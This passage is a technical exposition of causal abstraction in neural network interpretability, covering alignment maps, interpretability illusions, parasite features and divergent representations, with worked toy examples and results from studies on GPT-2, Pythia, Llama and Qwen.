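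### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, or some other simple class. In the adding network, a linear map cannot fit the algorithm that starts by computing the larger of x1 and x2, because the output after a linear swap is a linear function of the base and source inputs, and the larger of two numbers is not a linear function of them. In the experiments, linear maps also distinguished And-Or-And from And-Or, and trained language models from random ones.

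Requiring the map to be linear still doesn't guarantee that only one algorithm fits. In the adding network, linear maps fit both A and B, because one can swap the total of the first two units or the total of the last two equally well. Linear maps can also pass tests for reasons unrelated to how the network normally works. Sutter and colleagues report that the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn some of the task.

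A more basic objection is that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Linearity is an assumption about how networks store information, and a method that assumes it can hardly be used to test it. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks that clearly break this assumption. These networks remember a sequence by storing which symbol occurred in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's size. A linear map would miss such a variable and lead a researcher to reject a correct description. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a non-linear code in a pretrained large language model, though some variables have codes that need more than one dimension.

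If we restrict the map, we may miss variables that the network has, but if we don't, we find variables that it lacks. The title of Sutter and colleagues' paper refers to this dilemma. They see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, and they note that researchers never settled the same question about probes. They advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to think that the variable is encoded linearly.

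Their own experiments suggest a partial safeguard, applying the same class of maps to a network with random weights. If the map does as well there, a high score on the trained network is not evidence of anything the network learned. On Pythia, the eight-layer map fails this check and the linear map passes it. But we cannot use the check to choose between two algorithms that both fit better after training than before.

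### Requiring the map to generalise

The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, since it depends on every activation and every answer. One might therefore accept an alignment only if it works on inputs not used to find it. Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia's largest model in the naming task. In the main experiment, the new test sentences contained names the map had been trained on. When they used different names to train and test the maps, the non-linear map failed on the random model but still scored 100% on the trained model, where the linear map also did fairly well.

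This is the best evidence that a freely chosen map can succeed even when the network lacks the corresponding structure. The map for the random model had apparently memorised how to handle particular names, while the trained model has something that works for names in general. Testing on new data is not enough by itself. New sentences with familiar names had not revealed the difference, so the researcher has to guess which change will break a memorised map.

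Requiring the map to work on new inputs is less effective at ruling out rival algorithms. The test inputs for And-Or-And and And-Or were new too, and the non-linear map still fitted both. A layer that implements And-Or-And may retain enough information about the three pairs for a flexible map to work out q and "p or r" by a rule that also holds for new inputs. Such a map has learned to do part of the algorithm's computation rather than memorising inputs.

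### Accepting several correct descriptions

One can also take the theorem as good news. Geiger, Harding and Icard observe that its proof shows how to control a network. For any algorithm we choose, some set of edits makes the network respond as that algorithm would, and we can change one variable without disturbing the rest. On a widely held view of causal explanation, explaining something means knowing what would change it and how, and the edits give us that knowledge.

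The descriptions also don't contradict each other. Under one recoding, the adding network outputs 14 when we swap S, and under another it outputs 12 when we swap T. Both statements are true because the two swaps put different activations into the network. But in the non-linear construction, we could predict these results only because we had built them into φ. Such edits may also be too complicated for anyone to carry out. Geiger, Harding and Icard see the difficulty of finding some of the maps as a reason to hesitate before calling them good causal explanations.

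Their own account begins with a principle they call "no computation without abstraction": a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after some one-to-one recoding of its variables. They are inclined to say that this condition is also sufficient when the aim is only to explain one precisely defined behaviour.

They test the idea on two circuits that compare two pairs of bits. The two-step circuit is the algorithm of the hand-built comparison network, with one variable for each pair. The direct circuit computes the whole answer from the four bits at once, stores it in a variable D2, and copies it to the output. It also records in D1 whether the first pair matches, but nothing depends on D1.

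A one-to-one recoding turns the direct circuit into the two-step one. The first pair's variable is D1, and the second pair's is 1 if D1 and D2 agree. For instance, if neither pair matches, D1 is 0 and D2 is 1, so the second pair's variable is correctly 0. But to make the direct circuit behave as though the first pair matched, we must both set D1 to 1 and replace the function for D2 with one that depends only on the second pair. This does far more than overwrite an activation, because it adds the step that the circuit lacked.

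Most people would say that the direct circuit does not implement the two-step algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard are also somewhat reluctant to say that it does, but they find that the usual conditions for representation don't justify this reluctance. Those conditions are that a state carries information about something, that the system uses the information, and that the state can be wrong. They think the direct circuit meets all three for "the first pair matches", if the state is identified by the complicated edit that induces it.

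For them, the difference is in what the description predicts about new inputs. In their example, a child sees pairs of arrows for the first time. If the child has the two-step algorithm, the arrows only need to set the second pair's variable correctly. A system like the direct circuit has no such variable ready to use, so its single function would have to handle every new combination. The recoding makes the two circuits equivalent on the four bits, but it gives no reason to expect them to extend to arrows in the same way.

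For prediction, then, the algorithm's variables must correspond to something that Geiger, Harding and Icard call "native to how the system works". They tentatively favour linear maps for the same reason. If a network's later layers can easily use linearly encoded information, then a linearly encoded variable is more likely to be set by new inputs and used by later steps. The right restriction on maps may be different for brains, and it may depend on how a system learns. They still see theoretical use in a notion of implementation that ignores learning, but they think it gives too little information about behaviour that nobody has observed.

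A drawback of this account is that whether a network implements an algorithm, in the sense that matters for explanation, depends on both its present causal structure and which new inputs we care about. Two people with different purposes could therefore reach different conclusions about the same network.

It also needs predictions about more than correct answers. And-Or-And and And-Or agree on every input as long as their variables have the right values, so a network's successes on new inputs can't be evidence for one over the other, but its mistakes could be. Suppose the network is given an unfamiliar kind of item and sometimes computes incorrectly whether the middle pair matches. If it implements And-Or, the error is in q, and correcting that one variable should fix the answer whatever the other pairs are. If it implements And-Or-And, the error can enter "p and q" and "q and r" separately,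 and correcting one may leave the other wrong.

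## Can two unrelated directions together pass both tests?

Limiting the alignment map to rotations stops it from inventing arbitrary answers. But a rotation can still join a direction that carries a value and affects nothing to a direction that affects the output and carries nothing. Suppose a network adds three numbers with the hidden units

a = x1 + x2, b = 0, c = x1 + x2 + x3

and the output y = 2b + c. Unit a is the inert neuron again, with no outgoing weight. Unit b has an outgoing weight but no incoming ones, so it is 0 on every input. In ordinary runs the answer comes from c alone.

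Now let τ compute S as a + b. Without intervention, b is 0, so S equals x1 + x2 and the output is correct. The network is therefore observationally consistent with algorithm A. To swap S, we rotate the (a, b) plane, replace the coordinate along (1, 1), and leave the coordinate along (1, –1) unchanged. On the base (1, 3, 5), a is 4, and on the source (4, 5, 6), it is 9. The swap raises a + b from 4 to 9 and keeps a – b at 4. This gives a = 6.5 and b = 2.5, so y = 2 × 2.5 + 9 = 14, which is also A's output under the same swap.

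The swap works the same way on every pair of inputs. If x1 + x2 equals s in the base and s′ in the source, the swap sets b to (s′ – s)/2, and the output is (s′ – s) + (s + x3) = s′ + x3. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore 100%, and setting S to any chosen number along this direction also works. Yet if we set both a and b to 0, the network's output without a swap stays the same on every input. The swap adds a connection from a to b that the network lacks.

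To reveal this, one has to delete the whole plane. Deleting only the direction (1, 1) leaves a = 2 and b = –2 on the base input, so the output falls from 9 to 5, as A predicts for S = 0.

### Interpretability illusions

The example extends a smaller one by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. The smaller example has a single input x, hidden units a = x, b = 0 and c = x, and the same output rule. Nothing later in the network depends on a, so they call such a direction *causally disconnected*. A direction like b is *dormant*, meaning that it hardly varies between natural inputs but would change the output if its value were large enough. Swapping along a mixture of the two creates an *interpretability illusion*, in which the researcher appears to have found a variable that the swap itself created.

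If the direction lies at an angle α to the a axis, the swap changes b by (s′ – s) × cos α × sin α. This change is largest at 45°, where the direction mixes a and b equally. Distributed alignment search will therefore tend toward such a mixture if it finds no better direction.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 Small using the naming task, in which the giver's name appears twice and the correct continuation is the other name. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this to pick the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute little. The researchers trained one direction on its 3,072 hidden units and another on the residual stream just after it, which is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

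The percentages below give the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name when the name order comes from another prompt. A reduction above 100% means the preference reverses on average.

| What is swapped | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | –8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The part of it that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
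| The rest of it | 0% | 13.9% |

(For the residual stream, "later computation" means the three main heads that pick the name.)

The feed-forward layer turns its 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions in its activations have no effect on its output. If the trained direction carries a variable that the layer uses, removing the part that doesn't affect the output should not reduce its effect. Removing that part eliminated most of the effect in the feed-forward layer but little of it in the residual stream. The test prompts had new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so overfitting to particular names cannot explain the result.

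When the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random ones, they still found such a direction, and its effect was even stronger. The direction's existence is therefore weak evidence of what the layer learned. The researchers expect to find one in almost any feed-forward layer that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream.

They found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, where a swap could make the model output Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They also showed that such swaps are nearly equivalent to a known method of editing facts by changing a layer's weights. This may explain why that method can change a fact by editing layers that apparently don't store it.

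### Is the joined direction a real cause?

One can describe the hidden plane by other coordinates. Let p = a + b and q = a – b. Then 2b = p – q, and the output is

y = p – q + c.

In these coordinates, p is a cause of y. It carries x1 + x2 on every input, and the output depends on it with a weight of 1. The plane seems to have no effect on the output only because q carries the same sum with the opposite sign. Nothing in the equations makes a and b more real than p and q.

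*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) defends this reading. It compares the small network to the function x – x + x, which copies its input in two different ways, and rejects the word "illusion". Activations on natural inputs will usually vary partly along directions that the next layer ignores, so a good representation may have an ignored part too.

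They also argue that the splitting test rejects a direction that everyone accepts. In the single-input network, c carries x to the output. In the coordinates (a, b, c), its direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with that part keeps only 20% of the effect.

This figure depends on leaving the readable part at its reduced length. If we scale it to length 1, so that the swap replaces everything along that direction, it keeps the full effect, whereas Wu and colleagues expected scaling to make the loss larger. But the test still fails in this network, because the readable part of the illusory direction also keeps its full effect when scaled. The network has only one output, so every readable part points along the same direction. Without scaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the genuine one. The test is more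 informative in GPT-2, where the layer has 768 outputs and different directions have different readable parts.

Their objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The swap reduced the model's preference by 46.7% but changed its answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% also counts as a reduction in preference of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect matters when several components contribute to the same signal, since three such components together would change the answer.

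The two teams agree about where the name order is. In the residual stream after layer 8, intervening on a single direction changed the answer in 74.8% of cases in the first study and about 70% in the second. They disagree about what to call the direction in the feed-forward layer.

Makelov and colleagues concede that their small network looks different in rotated coordinates and that "ground truth" is hard to define for an explanation. They still prefer to interpret the layer as doing nothing, because strong signals that cancel almost exactly should be rare, and it would be surprising if every layer between two communicating components contained a pair of them. They also think that attention heads and feed-forward layers are natural units, because they tend to have different functions. In GPT-2, turning the illusory direction into an ordinary one would require coordinates that mix the two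 kinds of component.

For the a, b, c network, both sides could accept a fuller algorithm with three variables P, Q and C, each computed from the inputs, and Y = P – Q + C. It correctly predicts every swap along p, and it also predicts that an ordinary change in x1 + x2 moves P and Q together, so their effects cancel and the output follows C. Algorithm A includes the route through P but leaves out the route through Q that cancels it. Neither observational nor interventional consistency requires A to include the second route, because τ may ignore q and c.

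### Parasite features

*Parasite Features*, the 2026 paper by Sutter and colleagues, gives cases where joined directions score well in a trained network. The low score in GPT-2 had left that possibility open.

In one thought experiment, an English language model is given an extra neuron with no outgoing weights, which is –1 if a sentence has a masculine subject and 1 if it has a feminine one. The model already has a direction that decides between "is" and "are". An alignment map can combine the neuron and this direction into a single direction. Swapping the values along it between "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter" then makes gender control whether the verb is plural.

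Real models have no such added neuron, but they often have directions that separate inputs by gender. Sutter and colleagues define the two ingredients as follows, where h is the vector of activations and d and e are vectors of length 1.

- **Discriminative direction:** d separates the inputs by some property if h·d is above a threshold δ_d for every input with the property and below –δ_d for every input without it.
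- **Steering direction:** e controls the output if h·e above a threshold δ_e always gives one kind of output and h·e below –δ_e always gives the other.

An alignment map finds a *parasite feature* if it uses direction d to push activations along direction e, although the model processes the two independently. Independence is defined informally. A suggested sufficient condition is that d and e concern unrelated properties of the data, such as gender and verb number, and that moving along d doesn't shift the boundary that e sets. In less obvious cases, whether a feature is parasitic depends partly on the researcher's judgement.

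The illusions of Makelov and colleagues are a special case in which the discriminative direction is disconnected and the steering direction is dormant. More generally, the model may use both directions. For example, the discriminative direction may encode gender, which the model uses to choose pronouns, while the steering direction may be the one it normally uses to choose verbs.

### Why a linear map can always join them

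With an invertible linear map, swapping one coordinate changes the base activations h_b to

h_new = h_b + (r·(h_s – h_b)) w,

where h_s comes from the source run. The vector r reads a difference between the two runs, and w determines where that difference goes. A rotation forces r and w to be the same. A general linear map requires only that r·w = 1, so it can read in one place and write in another, and can amplify what it reads.

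Suppose unit b had an outgoing weight of 1 instead of 2. Swapping along (1, 1) would give 2.5 + 9 = 11.5, which is wrong. But with r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), we read the difference of 5 from a and add 5 to both a and b, and the output is 14 again.

Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists under three assumptions. The first two are that a steering direction and a discriminative direction exist. The third is that d and e are not parallel and that the activations are separated well enough:

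gap / spread > (max + δ_e) / (2δ_d).

Here *gap* is the smallest distance along e between any natural state and the nearer steering threshold, and *max* is the largest absolute value of any natural state along e. *Spread* is the largest difference along d between two inputs that agree on the property.

The proof sets r = d and chooses w so that each unit read along d moves the activations k units along e. Two inputs that disagree on the property differ by more than 2δ_d along d, so a swap between them moves the activations by more than 2kδ_d along e. The swap must move the activations to the other side from any starting point, so 2kδ_d must be at least max + δ_e. Two inputs that agree on the property differ along d by at most the spread, so a swap between them moves the activations by at most k × spread, which must be less than the gap.

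For example, suppose δ_d = 2, spread = 1, δ_e = 1, max = 3 and gap = 1.5. Then k must lie between 1 and 1.5. With k = 1.25, a swap between unlike inputs moves the state by more than 5, enough to take it from –3 past the threshold at 1. A swap between like inputs moves it by at most 1.25, too little to cross a threshold.

A second theorem covers rotations, but it needs stricter assumptions because a rotation cannot amplify its input. One of these assumptions, that δ_d exceeds max + δ_e, does not hold in this example.

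The proof also relies on a condition that the theorem doesn't list, which is that the model's output without a swap must already match the algorithm's. The proof shows that a swap between like inputs leaves the output unchanged, so the output after the swap matches the algorithm's prediction only if the original output did. The gender example breaks this condition. The algorithm assigns a plural verb to a singular feminine subject, but the model produces a singular one when nothing is swapped. Swapping such a sentence with itself therefore reveals the mismatch under any map.

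### Gender and carrying in trained models

Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They rotated the activations, applied an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates, and swapped one of those two. They made all their edits in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as less prone to illusions.

In Pythia-1b, the map was trained on 400 pairs of sentences to make the subject's gender control the verb's number. Swaps between new sentences had a strong effect, and did so more consistently than with a rotation alone. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best swap using the map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both methods multiplied the odds by about 12, so the map's extra flexibility made no difference.

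When two sentences had the same gender, the training target was an unchanged output. This avoids the conflict with the undisturbed model, but it means that the gender algorithm passes only a version of the interventional test. No researcher would propose that algorithm, but researchers had proposed the carry in an addition problem as a real variable, so the carry is a more serious case.

Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, but ordinary distributed alignment search had found little sign of a carry. The more flexible map found a carry in layer 20, and swapping it nearly always produced the answer the algorithm predicts, even on new problems. The model's answers without intervention also match the algorithm's, so the algorithm passes both tests on outputs, apart from a small error rate.

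Three further results suggest that the model doesn't use the variable they found.

The same kind of map could make the carry worth any whole number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy in every case. For example, one can write an algorithm in which a carry contributes 3, although nobody adds this way. It computes the right answer minus 3 whenever there is a carry, then adds the 3 back. For 27 + 64 it gets 91, or 88 if someone removes the carry. This algorithm also gives the right answer on every undisturbed input, so neither test rules it out.

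For the second result, the researchers moved prompts to points all over the plane formed by the two coordinates and plotted how the answer changed. Problems with and without a carry formed two clusters along one diagonal, but both clusters lay in a region where the answer didn't change. The answer rose or fell by 10 only when they moved a prompt along the other diagonal. The gender map showed the same pattern. For comparison, they trained a map on real agreement between singular or plural subjects and their verbs. In that map, each cluster lay in the region that produces its own verb form, so moving a prompt from one cluster to the other changed the verb.

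In the third test, they deleted the plane. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.12% on average, give or take 0.13 points. The drop is slightly larger than expected by chance, but much smaller than the drop that losing the carry should cause. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 produce a carry, so a model that could never carry would get nearly half the problems wrong.

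As Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, models can compensate for deleted parts, so a small drop doesn't fully establish that the plane is unused. For example, a network could have a hidden unit h = x1 + x2 and output h + x3, with a backup in later parts that recomputes x1 + x2 from the inputs when h is 0. If the inputs are always at least 1, the backup never acts in ordinary runs. Deleting h by setting it to 0 doesn't change the output, although h normally carries the sum.

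The table compares three networks using the base (1, 3, 5) and the source (4, 5, 6). "The whole group" means the plane (a, b) in the first network and the unit h in the other two.

| Edit | Joined directions | h, no backup | h with backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Swap S | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Swap the whole group | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| Delete the whole group | 9 | 5 | 9 |

Swapping the whole group distinguishes the joined directions from both genuine variables, whereas deletion does not distinguish them from the variable that has a backup. The picture of the plane shows what happens when a prompt moves to another prompt's position. This is the same information the whole-group swap gives, so the picture is better evidence than deletion alone. It can still mislead if a network really computes two signals that cancel, which researchers have seen to some extent between attention heads.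 None of this proves that Llama has no carry variable.

### States the network never reaches

In the a, b, c network, swapping S sets b to 2.5, a value that no input can produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies such *divergent representations*, internal states outside the range that a network reaches without intervention.

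Even swapping one coordinate between two natural states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural states for some class fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Swapping coordinates avoids this only if the natural states fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in language models. Distributed alignment search, adding average differences, and reconstructing states with sparse autoencoders all produced states that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differ from each other.

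Such a difference may not matter. Setting a to 100 puts the state far from any natural one, but nothing depends on a. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless to a claim about behaviour if it lies in the *behavioural null-space*, the set of changes that leave the output of all later computation the same. A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, as b = 2.5 does, or changes behaviour in situations the researcher didn't test. Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim, and b = 2.5 is harmless if the aim is only to control the sum.

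They propose adding a penalty when training the alignment to keep swapped states close to natural ones. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. In artificial tasks, applying the penalty only along the swapped directions also made swaps work better on unfamiliar inputs. They regard the method as a first step because it discourages both harmless and pernicious divergence.

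However, natural-looking states are not enough to show that the network implements A. In the a, b, c network, a linear map can read the difference of 5 from a and add it to both a and c. The swap then produces a = 9, b = 0 and c = 14, the same state that the input (4, 5, 5) produces, and y is 14. The swap uses no dormant direction and agrees with A on every pair, but a still has no outgoing weight, and c still adds all three inputs in one step. Sutter and colleagues point out that the steering direction of a parasite feature may likewise be active in ordinary runs, so an edit can produce a state that is common in the model.

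### Finding the wrong pathway

Checking the size of an edit doesn't help much either. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) observes that a swap along one direction never moves the activations further than the full difference between the two runs, so it can open a dormant pathway without an unusually large change. The paper instead compares the effect of the trained direction with the effect of swapping all the activations at the same place. In GPT-2's feed-forward layer, the trained direction has an effect of 46.7% and the full swap has an effect of –8%, which is a clear warning. But the direction that Makelov, Lange and Nanda accepted in the residual stream also has a larger effect than the full swap (140.7% against 123.6%), and in their single-input network the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the full swap. That equality depends on including c. Swapping only a and b has no effect,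 so the comparison works only if one knows which activations to swap together.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports the most systematic test of such checks. It used four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were to choose "he" or "she" and to choose "is" or "are". Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in the models that do nothing on any of the test prompts but can affect the answer when an intervention pushes activations outside their usual range. They then switched the pathways off to find out which successful interventions depended on them.

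They scored each check by how often it ranked an intervention that succeeded through a planted pathway as more suspicious than one that succeeded without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Two common checks measure how far the activations at the site of the edit are from natural ones. They scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never above 0.62 on either task. Interventions that used a planted pathway often looked more natural than those that didn't, perhaps because the pathway lets a small edit change the answer.

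Their own check reruns the edited model while holding each neuron in later layers within the range it has in natural runs that give the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons outside their ranges. In the three larger models, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual. A version that also considers combinations scored between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of those cases, but did no better than guessing on pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B.

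The a, b, c network shows why combinations matter. Holding b to its only natural value, 0, returns the swapped output from 14 to 9 and exposes the trick. But in the other coordinates, the swap leaves p = 9 and q = 4, which are ordinary values individually and unusual only in that they differ.

The check would probably miss a parasite feature altogether if the feature steers along a direction that the model normally uses. For example, when a gender feature makes the model choose a plural verb, the later neurons may behave just as they do after a plural subject.

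Training makes the problem worse, because it rewards whatever changes the answer. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search on models whose planted pathways pushed neurons out of range. Between 81% and 100% of the method's successes relied mostly on those pathways. On the verb task, where the models' own signal is stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen.

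A penalty for unusual activity in later layers helped in GPT-2, the only model in which they tried it. On the pronoun task, it cut the share of successes that used a planted pathway from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred the search from the directions that carry the genuine signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes still used a planted pathway. The penalty steers the search towards a real mechanism when one is available, but doesn't stop it from finding a false one when none is.

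In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their usual range. A possible exception is Qwen's verb task, where 49 of 154 successes did so when the search was barred from the main directions. The low rate for standard interventions is encouraging, but the measure detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which each neuron stayed within its range. It also covers only feed-forward neurons at the last word of the prompt, and compensation by later layers can distort it, as it can distort the deletion test.
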